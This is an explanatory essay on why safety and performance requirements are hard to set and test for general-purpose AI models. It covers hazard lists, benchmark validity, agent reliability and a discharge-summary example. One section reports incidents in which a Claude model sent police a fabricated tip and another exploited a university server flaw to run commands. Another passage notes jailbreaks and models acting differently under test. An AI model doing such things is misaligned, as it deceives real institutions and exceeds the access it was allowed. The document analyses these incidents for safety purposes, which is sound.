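A tester also needs a measure, and a natural choice is to count the heart attacks for which the model did not advise an ambulance. But a model that always advised one would score perfectly, while giving the same advice to 499 people who were not having a heart attack for every one who was. The smoke alarm standard includes a test for false alarms, in which hamburgers are broiled under the alarm. A general-purpose model would need a similar test for each kind of person who might ask.

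The data requirements have the same gaps, because the scenarios in a dataset come from the hazard analysis, which is never finished for a general-purpose model.

Outsiders, at least, also lack the operational profile, which is how often each kind of request occurs. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (2024), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, compares general-purpose models with a model that helps a bank decide on loans. The loan model has fixed inputs and predicts only whether an applicant will repay, and nobody is likely to use it to draft emails or give medical advice. Evaluators of a general-purpose model have to foresee its uses before they can look for harms.

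Surveys can help fill the gap, but people will probably leave out malicious or embarrassing uses, according to the Brookings publication. Researchers could study a public set of 570,000 ChatGPT conversations, but only the companies had the logs needed for a broad picture of use.

### Khlaaf's argument from the operating envelope

In a paper written in 2023 but not posted to arXiv until 2026, Khlaaf traces these difficulties to the lack of an operating envelope, meaning stated limits on where and how a system is meant to work. She argues that without one, evaluating the risk and safety of a general model is "intractable", because it has too many applications and therefore too many risks.

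Risk combines the probability and the severity of a harm, and both depend on where the system operates. An automated car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so a risk assessment of the car has to specify the roads and the weather. Khlaaf therefore concludes that a model for use in many fields needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This holds even when the same hazard appears in several fields, because its causes and consequences can differ.

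Khlaaf compares this with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. It has no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles across all domains. She thinks it would be unproductive and contrary to established safety practice to suppose that assessors must first work out how to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

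The comparison with aircraft isn't exact, because a type certificate covers a design, not each journey, and an airline can use the same type to carry holidaymakers or freight. But the airline has that freedom because the aircraft has a maximum weight, speed and altitude, and engineers have tested or calculated what happens up to those limits. A developer can limit the length of a question to a language model, but that limit is little help in judging whether a wrong answer could hurt somebody.

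One of Khlaaf's sample entries shows how little an assessor can say about a hazard without knowing what the model will be used for. The hazard is that a language model produces biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. She rates its severity as "critical", the second-worst of four grades, and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, a hundredfold range. The same biased paragraph would also have quite different consequences for a hiring manager than for a novelist. The entry is only an illustration of the terms, but it would be hard to derive a limit from it.

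Khlaaf sees two further obstacles. General models produce new kinds of failure, partly at random, so assessors can't quantify a tolerable risk as they have for industrial control systems. And many of the methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proofs that a program does what its specification requires, don't work for trained models. AI components share this second problem, but their developers can partly compensate by counting failures in a stated domain, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

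Other researchers had tried to list every harm that a language model might cause, but Khlaaf objects that such lists do not show how a harm applies to a particular system, how probable it is or how to look for it. She is just as critical of a framework for code-writing models that she published with colleagues in 2022, because she now considers its "hazard sources" too general to guide a systematic search.

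### Coglianese and Crum's argument from variety

Coglianese and Crum take the perspective of those who would have to write the rules, and attribute the difficulty to variety in design, use and problems.

Developers cannot keep a model's design constant, because training is so complex that nobody can produce exactly the same model twice. A small change in the data or hardware can have unforeseen effects. A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested.

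The variety of uses is a bigger difficulty. Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found at least a hundred categories of use among the hundreds of millions of people who use large language models each week. Even one activity can involve several uses. In the hiring example from Brookings, an employer might use a model to screen applications or summarise interview notes, a candidate might use it to write a cover letter, and a former manager might use it to write the reference. A test for bias in a model's screening of applications would reveal little about the references it writes.

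The problems a general-purpose model causes depend on how it is used and who uses it. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a model that invents court cases. An experienced lawyer should notice, but a prisoner representing himself probably won't. The model makes this error at the same rate for both, but only the prisoner is likely to be harmed.

Coglianese and Crum think performance standards may be unusable in many or even most cases, because such standards require knowing the problems beforehand and checking compliance afterwards. The exception is a general-purpose model restricted to one function. Besides medical advice, they mention a legal research tool that checks citations and one that checks whether contracts comply with requirements. A tester could measure the errors either tool makes.

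Their restaurant example shows how easily the exception can stop applying. Suppose the owner allows the ordering assistant to send the kitchen the wrong dish in no more than 1 order in 200. A mistake wastes a plate of food, so the limit is reasonable. Then customers start asking the assistant whether the pesto contains nuts. If it gets 1 in 200 of these answers wrong and 20 customers ask each day, it gives a wrong answer about every ten days, and any of these errors could kill someone.

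Coglianese and Crum describe the restaurant repurposing the model, but the use may change without the restaurant doing anything. If the assistant accepts free text, a customer can change the use by asking a question, and the owner may not find out. Restricting a model to one function therefore has to mean more than intending it for that function.

### Testing a thousand uses

A developer might respond by listing the uses and testing each one. Coglianese and Crum accept that developers can observe a broad range of uses, and suggest that AI tools might help forecast more. If the list has 1,000 uses, each with the detector's limit of 1 failure in 2,000, the formula for failure-free tests gives 5,990 tests per use, or 5.99 million in total.

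Computers can run six million requests through a model quickly, but someone has to decide whether each answer was acceptable. If a qualified person takes five minutes per answer, the marking takes about 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 years of full-time work. Another AI model could do much of the marking, but it would need to be right far more often than the model under test, just as the pedestrian detector's test labels had to be far more accurate than the detector.

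A good model would also almost certainly fail at least one of the 1,000 tests. A model that fails on 1 request in 20,000 would, like an equally good detector, fail about one test in four, or roughly 260 in all. To have a 95 percent chance of passing every test, it could fail on no more than about 1 request in 117 million. Testers could avoid this by allowing a few failures per use, but they would then need considerably more than six million test requests.

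This work would provide no evidence about unlisted uses. If the listed uses covered 99 percent of requests to a service that receives ten million a day, 100,000 requests a day would still fall outside the tests. There is no reason to expect those requests to be safer than the rest.

A developer who has the logs doesn't need the list and can instead have experts review 5,990 real conversations chosen at random. If the experts find no serious failures, the developer can conclude that the model fails seriously in fewer than 1 conversation in 2,000, a figure that includes uses nobody had thought of. This method is much better than working through a list, but an outside tester can't use it without the company's help.

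A sample of conversations is still weak evidence about rare uses. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is about a tight chest, a sample of 5,990 has a 55 percent chance of containing none. The model could give dangerous advice in every such conversation and still usually pass. The expert who marks a conversation also has to know what the user wanted and what happened next, and may not be able to tell either from the log.

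### The same model with a different mix of requests

Even a perfect sample of last month's conversations applies only to last month's mix of requests. Suppose a model fails on 0.01 percent of ordinary requests and 5 percent of hard ones. Its overall failure rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind occurs:

overall rate = (share of ordinary requests × 0.01%) + (share of hard requests × 5%)

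| Share of hard requests | Overall failure rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 5% | 0.26% | 1 in 390 |
| 20% | 1.0% | 1 in 100 |
| All | 5% | 1 in 20 |

When the share of hard requests rises from 1 to 20 percent, the same model fails about 17 times as often. It would meet a limit of one failure per 2,000 requests only while hard requests stayed below about 0.8 percent of the total.

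The pedestrian detector had the same weakness on rainy nights, but the carmaker could use weather records to estimate how often it rains at night in each city where the car is sold, and could exclude heavy fog from the domain. The developer of a general-purpose model may have one customer who offers homework help and another who runs a night-time health line. The homework service might send almost no hard requests while the health line sends almost only hard ones, so a single published failure rate would mislead at least one of them.

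The mix of requests can also change because the model improves. People who get good answers to simple questions may start asking harder ones. A new version could therefore fail less often on every kind of request and still have a higher overall failure rate, because a larger share of its requests are hard.

The developer could publish separate rates for ordinary and hard requests, and each buyer could then weight them by its own mix of requests. But the example is invented, which made "hard" easy to define. Real requests are hard for many reasons, and the developer has to know which reason is relevant before sorting requests by it.

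### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A 2026 incident offers a way to check whether a hazard list written in advance would have helped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts certain unintended actions by the AI company's Claude models into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which has a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.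 The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had gone no further.

Anthropic had in effect already given the model a short hazard list. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip does not seem to have broken any of the first four rules. It deleted nothing and damaged no computer, so whether it broke the last depends on what "destructive" means. A reviewer checking the run against the list could reasonably have passed it.

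A better list might have included the tip, depending on how the analyst drew it up. An analyst going through uses or subjects would have had to think of the police, then of murder, then of a public form for witnesses. Since the pages were random, the analyst would have had as much reason to consider almost any other page on the web.

Listing the model's possible actions is more promising. On a web page the model could read, click, type and submit, and "submit" leads easily to the hazard "sends invented information to a real organisation". That entry would have justified software that blocked every submission, and the police would have received nothing. The hazard is easier to see in hindsight, but it seems a careful analyst could have identified it beforehand.

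The analyst still couldn't have given the entry a single severity rating, because submitting a form might sign somebody up for a newsletter or send detectives after an innocent man. Blocking every form would also prevent the model from booking a table at a restaurant. An instruction might not have been enough either, since Fortune also describes a Claude model that submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

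Another of Anthropic's cases is harder to fit on a list of hazards. Claude Mythos Preview, another of the company's models, was working on a scientific analysis and could not reach a tool hosted by a university. Bot Mutiny reports that the model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. A list of cybersecurity hazards would include breaking into a server, but a list written for scientific analysis, which was the model's use here, probably wouldn't.

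If a hazard is missing from the list, monitoring has to catch it. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Engineers never have a complete hazard list for a component either. Yang and Wang's monitor, for example, had no rule for pedestrians the detector labelled as statues. Safety engineers also certify some general-purpose parts, such as operating systems. On this view, a language model poses the same kind of problem as a brake, with more unknowns.

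The objection is partly right, since no sharp line separates a narrow use from an open one. But a component has two protections against an incomplete list of hazards. Its domain limits what can happen, and tests drawn from its operational profile include unlisted situations about as often as they occur in use. For example, a random sample of city encounters includes pedestrians with umbrellas even if the hazard analysis doesn't mention them. A general-purpose model has no such domain, and the company's logs record only what people have asked so far.

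A stronger version of the objection is that some harms don't depend on a particular use. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them or why. Khlaaf's point that consequences differ between fields has little force here, because the consequences would be terrible in every field. Developers rely on the same idea when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards or stop.

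Most of the six parts of a requirement can be filled in for such a harm. The function is to withhold the instructions. Experts can write the test requests and judge whether an answer would help somebody, and a regulator can set a limit. The requirement also needs a test for false alarms, because a model that refused every question about chemistry would be useless to chemistry students.

The operating conditions are the difficult part to specify, because the user may be trying to make the model fail. Coglianese and Crum note that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards with a few cleverly worded prompts. If 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting the instructions. Because the failure is systematic, the same wording is likely to work for anyone who copies it. A failure rate per request therefore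 means little, and a better requirement would state how much skilled effort the safeguards must withstand. A tester could measure that, for example, by giving a team of specialists a fixed number of hours to get around them.

Limits on actions can also work without a defined use. "The model shall not spend money or submit a form without a person's approval" applies both to booking a holiday and to browsing police websites, and software outside the model can enforce it. A rule that the model must not reveal personal data from its training can also work without a defined use, provided that the tester knows what those data contain.

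Questions about medicines fall in between. A nurse or a worried parent may need to know what dose of a common drug is dangerous, and a suicidal person may ask in the same words. A developer can name the harm but cannot write a rule that is right for all three without knowing who is asking.

The objection doesn't apply to requirements whose correct value depends on how the model is used, such as the acceptable rate of wrong health advice, the acceptable failure rate across all uses, and the necessary safety integrity level. A developer could show that a model withholds every weapon recipe and never submits a form without approval, and still not know how often it tells people having heart attacks to go to bed.

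## What benchmark scores show about a general-purpose model

Developers of general-purpose models usually report performance with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models, so it contains some of the six parts of a requirement, including a measure and a test method. A regulator could add a limit, such as 95 percent, and the result would look much like a performance standard.

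Suppose the company with the chest-pain app is choosing a model, and one candidate has answered 95 percent of 500 medical exam questions correctly. Five questions help to decide whether that score can support a requirement for the app:

- Which tasks did the testers sample? Examiners wrote these 500 for doctors. The 25 that the model got wrong could all be about skin rashes, or they could all be about heart attacks.
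- What counted as success? The model had to pick one of four options, and the app's users won't offer it any.
- How many times did the testers run each task? If they ran it once, nobody knows whether the model would give the same answer tomorrow.
- What software surrounded the model? The app will add its own instructions and perhaps a record of earlier messages.
- How do the tasks relate to the intended use? An exam question includes the relevant facts, but the app's users may leave some out.

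Even a well-made exam can lack construct validity for the app. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. An exam that tests medical knowledge well may still be a poor test of how well the app sorts people with chest pain.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A small language model then removed articles that were not about what models can do, reported no test results, or needed audio or video, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

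For each benchmark, an expert recorded the quality it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring method and the claims its makers based on the results. GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are short word problems, and the scoring method checks whether the final answer exactly matches the right one.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
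|---|---|
| Defines the quality it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chooses at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. People define "harmlessness" in many ways, for example, so two benchmarks for it could rank the same models differently without either containing a mistake.

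The finding on random sampling is the most serious for a performance requirement, because a measured failure rate applies to real use only if the tasks follow the operational profile. More than four in five benchmarks used no random sampling, and those that did usually drew from tasks their makers had defined rather than from records of what people ask. About one in eight benchmarks relied entirely on data that happened to be available.

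Benchmark data chosen for convenience can subtly mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

Another problem is contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions or close copies get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep some questions secret.

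The percentages are approximate. Two experts separately reviewed a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers now use most.

A benchmark can still be valid for a narrow claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, and see a problem only when people treat the score as a measure of general logical reasoning. The company with the chest-pain app would be overgeneralizing in a similar way if it relied on the exam score.

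### What counts as success, and on which tasks

A headline figure can describe a lower success rate than readers assume. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the "time horizon" to compare models' abilities with people's. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes 50 percent of the time. A model with a horizon of 24 hours therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, finds that abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

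To see how far this is from the failure rates in safety standards, suppose that halving a task's length doubles the odds of success.

| Success rate | Longest task at that rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 15 minutes |
| 99.95% (1 failure in 2,000) | 43 seconds |

The last row is unreliable because it extends the assumption far beyond what 24-hour tasks can show, and a model may fail a short task for reasons unrelated to its length. But it illustrates how a model can have a long horizon and still have a high failure rate on much shorter tasks. The 50 percent level also takes far less work to measure. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 2,000 requires 5,990 tasks without a failure. If each task took a person 24 hours, timing one person on each would take about 80 years of full-time work.

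A model's success also depends on whether anyone can check the answer. METR's latest tests include tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A high score on problems with one right answer is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would, for example, persuade a reluctant patient to call an ambulance.

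An average over different kinds of tasks can hide large differences in performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete assignments from its own researchers without help. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated rates for August to mid-October as 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. A team that assigned equal numbers of both would see an average of 52 percent, which is 27 percentage points away from the rate for either task.

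These figures come from real work, so they are more relevant than a benchmark to how OpenAI uses the agents. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its comparison of success rates in March and October.

### Average success and dependability

A model that does a task correctly 90 percent of the time will do it correctly eight times in a row only 43 percent of the time, if each run is independent (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

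| Success rate per run | All 8 runs succeed | All 100 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | Almost never |
| 90% | 43% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 92% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 99.6% | 95% |

A developer can also count a task as solved if at least one of several runs succeeds. If each run has a 90 percent chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed in all but one case in 100 million. That measure is reasonable for mathematics, where a checker can pick out a valid proof, but it would make no sense for the chest-pain app, whose user gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right.

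A model with a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task will succeed eight times running on about 43 percent of tasks. A model that always succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and always fails the rest will succeed eight times running on 90 percent. Both models have the same average, so a benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish between them. But the second model's failures are confined to particular tasks, which a tester can find and a company can exclude.

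In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference and several related ones. They took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers don't judge reliability by average performance alone. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. They used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

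Every agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random 20 percent of the time. They calculated twelve measures of four properties.

| Property | What the measures cover | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources | Outcomes varied between runs for all models |
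| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded | Most models coped with failures and formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | The match improved in recent models, but separation did not improve noticeably on GAIA |
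| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

The measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. If an agent approves a valid refund in three runs out of five, p is 0.6 and the score for that task is 0.04. The score is 1 if the agent approves the refund every time, but also if it wrongly refuses every time, so a requirement would also need to set a minimum accuracy.

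Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

Results on reworded prompts matter a great deal for a general-purpose model because no one can make users phrase a request in a standard way. For example, a model might tell a man to go to hospital when he writes "my chest feels tight" but not when he writes "there's a weight on my chest". A test that uses only the first wording would miss this fault.

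Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1 percent would still have a high average. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with violations and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1 task out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4 out of 100. A safety standard would need a separate limit for each grade of severity.

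The benchmark can also be faulty. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the marking key. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. When they compared these with the full set, the agents' confidence matched their results better on the 26, partly because the faulty key had penalised agents that were confident and right.

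Rabanser and colleagues accept that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, since a model that is always right is perfectly consistent. But they argue that this holds only close to perfect accuracy, which models have not reached on realistic tasks, so reliability still needs to be measured separately. Developers have released stronger models since the study, so current agents may be more consistent than those it tested. Even a score close to 100 percent would not show that a model is reliable enough for a safety function, because a model that succeeds on 99 percent of runs has only a 37 percent chance of succeeding 100 times in a row.

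The study is more useful for comparing models than for showing that any of them is dependable enough. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task, so five successes can't distinguish it from an agent that fails once in 2,000 runs. The study's two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the language model that judged safety violations may have made errors. The researchers turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's answers where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

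The consistency a buyer needs depends on whether someone checks the work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can use an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. The same error rate would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without human review.

### The software around the model

A benchmark score measures a model together with the software that connects it to the test. Developers call this software a harness. It determines which tools the model can use, what information it keeps between steps, and what happens when a conversation becomes too long.

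ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places a model in small interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to *Results*, a table from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. That run used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version of the model scored 99.9 percent with an adapted harness and 62.7 percent with the standard one.

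The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which test setup is fairer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did much better once it could keep its reasoning and compress old material. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the official score was 7.8 percent because the harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for everybody, without developer-specific settings, makes the comparison fair.

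Both positions are reasonable because they suit different purposes. A comparison of models should hold everything else constant, while a buyer wants to know how well a product works with the software it comes with. The buyer's purpose matters more for a performance requirement, and neither ARC-AGI-3 score applies if the buyer's software differs from both harnesses.

A requirement should therefore specify the model version, instructions, tools, memory settings and number of attempts, and the tester should repeat the test when any of them changes. Changes to the harness can worsen a model's answers as well as improve them. If the chest-pain app compresses old messages to save money and drops the one in which the man mentioned his earlier heart attack, its advice could become much worse even though the model hasn't changed.

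Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a test with the right software may not match ordinary use.

### Predicting success from abilities

Some researchers think testers can do better than counting a model's successes on each set of tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a task it hasn't been tested on.

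The method first rates how much each task demands of a model on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and identifying relevant information. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, explains that a language model assigns the ratings, from 0 to 5, by following written rubrics. The researchers then compare the ratings with the tested model's successes and failures to build its ability profile, which shows how demanding a task it can handle on each scale. To predict the model's result on a new task, they rate that task and compare its demands with the profile.

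In tests on 15 language models and 63 tasks, the method predicted success on individual questions better than methods that use only the question's text. Its advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks.

This is a serious answer to the problem of open uses. A restaurant owner who never thought of testing questions about nuts could still learn something about how the model would handle them from the abilities they require. A good theory of a model's abilities would let testers draw conclusions about many untested tasks from a few tests, just as physics lets testers of smoke alarms rely on three samples.

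The predictions are not accurate enough for that yet. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported in 2025 that they were right about 88 percent of the time for models such as GPT-4o. Suppose a company uses such predictions to decide which questions a model may answer. Suppose also that the model would get 900 of every 1,000 questions right, and that the predictions are correct for 88 percent of those and 88 percent of the rest. The company would then let through 792 questions that the model gets right and 12 that it gets wrong. The failure rate would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 67, which is still about 30 times a limit of 1 in 2,000. To meet that limit while letting through the same good answers, the method would have to catch 99.6 percent of the failures.

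Predictions may improve, but rare failures are hard to predict from a model's general abilities because some have little to do with how demanding the task is. A model might confuse two medicines with similar names yet answer much harder questions about both. A question that exposed this confusion would be rated low on every scale, so the method would predict success.

An ability profile could still save a company a lot of testing, because ruling out a model takes far less precision than approving one. If the profile predicts that a model will give 1 in 10 people with chest pain the wrong advice, the company can drop that model without running 5,990 tests. It can also focus its tests on the kinds of question the profile shows to be difficult, as long as it also tests some that seem easy.

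## Fitting a general-purpose model to one defined use

A processor's maker may not know whether a customer will put it in a brake controller or a car radio. Engineers still build safe brake controllers with such processors, and a company that wants to build a safe product from a general-purpose model can start from their methods.

### Parts that nobody designed for the product

ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier guesses what a future vehicle will need and designs the part for that. It then states assumptions of use, the conditions that the buyer must meet for the supplier's safety claims to hold. For a processor, these might be that the chip stays below 125 °C and that a separate timer restarts it if its program hangs. The carmaker compares each assumption with its own design. If the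 chip would sit beside the engine and exceed 125 °C, the carmaker has to move it, cool it or find evidence that it still works at the higher temperature.

Medical device makers often lack full information about the parts they buy. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has rules for "software of unknown provenance", which means ready-made software that was not developed for a medical device, or software whose development records are missing. The device maker has to specify what it needs the software to do, record the exact version, and check any published list of bugs for ones that could contribute to a hazard.

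Both methods work less well for a language model that runs on its supplier's servers.

| | Processor | Operating system | Language model on the supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can state about failures | A failure rate per hour and a list of design faults | A list of known bugs | Average scores on benchmarks |
| How the part changes | The buyer orders a new version | The buyer installs an update | The supplier can change it remotely |

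A processor's list of faults might include an instruction that gives a wrong result under two particular conditions, so a programmer can avoid using it under those conditions. The equivalent entry for a language model would be "sometimes leaves out a medicine". The buyer can't design around that, because nobody knows which medicine it will leave out or for which patient.

Remote changes to a model are a separate problem. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, recently worked with seven AI products in its AI Airlock test programme. According to its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, participants found that an outside supplier's model can change in ways that are hard to tie to any one update.

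A buyer can therefore follow the format of assumptions of use but has to produce most of the evidence itself. The supplier can still make some useful promises, such as to keep a version available and unchanged until a stated date.

### From a general-purpose model to an AI component

The buyer's part of the work has six steps:

1. choose one use;
2. define the users and the setting;
3. restrict the inputs, outputs and tools;
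4. fix the model version;
5. test the whole product on that use;
6. test again after each change.

One example is the discharge summary, which a hospital sends to the family doctor when a patient goes home. It covers the diagnosis, test results, medicines and follow-up. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports that an NHS England tool for drafting these summaries is live at two London hospital trusts. According to *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026), senior doctors raised concerns that drafts in the pilot at one of the trusts, Chelsea and Westminster, could lose clinically relevant information. In Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, researchers say some AI drafts contained incorrect information. The product below and its limits are invented.

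The model's one defined use is to draft discharge summaries for adults leaving a general medical ward. A hospital doctor corrects and approves each draft. This use excludes children, maternity patients and people moving to another hospital.

For the second step, Khlaaf proposes describing an AI system's operational design domain in five categories. Assessors go through all five for every hazard, including any that seem irrelevant.

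| Category | What it covers | The discharge product | A sample hazard: the draft omits a new blood thinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health | A patient who needs the drug to prevent a stroke |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses the system, works on it or appears in its data | Hospital doctor, family doctor, patient | The hospital doctor doesn't notice the gap |
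| Vector | The part of the system where the problem arises | Patient record, model, approval screen | The drug appears only in another team's typed note |
| Protected characteristics | Age, sex, race, disability, language and others | Older patients, patients who need an interpreter | Older patients take more medicines, so a draft has more to miss |
| Assets | Data, equipment, staff, money | Confidential records, doctors' time | The patient's medicines record |

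The table then gives each hazard a severity and a likelihood, before and after any safeguards. This omission could kill somebody, so it belongs in the worst of Khlaaf's four severity grades. Khlaaf does not specify how to estimate likelihood, but here the hospital can estimate it from its tests.

Her second category also requires the hospital to decide which role the approving doctor has. Khlaaf lists nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors and being accountable for the result. A doctor needs time to read the record in order to correct errors. If the hospital relies on doctors to correct errors but gives them only enough time to sign off and be accountable, its safety calculation is wrong.

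In the third step, the restrictions confine the model to its defined use more than any instruction does. The software gives the model only one patient's record for one admission. The model can't search the web, place orders or send the letter. The output has fixed fields for diagnosis, allergies, medicines, unfinished tests and follow-up.

Ordinary software copies the current medicines from the prescribing system, so the model cannot omit them. If a field is empty, the screen shows "nothing found, please check", so the doctor can see the omission. The model still has to explain why a drug was stopped and find anything that exists only in typed notes.

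The fourth step depends on who runs the model. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes. One that uses a supplier's servers needs a contract that fixes the version and a plan for when the supplier retires it. The hospital could also run the same 50 old records through the model every week and compare the drafts. If the average draft suddenly lists fewer medicines, something has changed, even if the supplier's release notes list no changes.

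### A limit on serious omissions

Suppose the hospital discharges 40,000 patients a year and will tolerate a serious omission in 40 of their summaries, or 1 in 1,000. The hospital needs to define "serious omission" so that two doctors would apply the term in the same way. The definition might be any missing item that could lead to death, lasting harm or readmission if the family doctor never learned of it.

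The hospital should first count the serious omissions in summaries that doctors write unaided. Experts who advised the AI Airlock made a similar point about transcription, where some wanted fewer than one error in 100, a rate clinicians could not guarantee themselves. If unaided doctors make a serious omission in 1 summary in 50, a limit of 1 in 1,000 could keep out a product that would prevent much harm. A limit somewhat below the doctors' rate would be easier to defend.

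The limit applies to approved summaries, so the hospital has to decide both how often the model's drafts can contain serious omissions and what share of those omissions doctors must catch. If doctors catch 80 percent, one in every 200 drafts can contain a serious omission. That makes 200 faulty drafts a year, of which doctors miss 40. The result depends heavily on how carefully doctors read the drafts.

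| Omissions that doctors catch | Faulty summaries sent out each year |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 80% | 40 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 20% | 160 |

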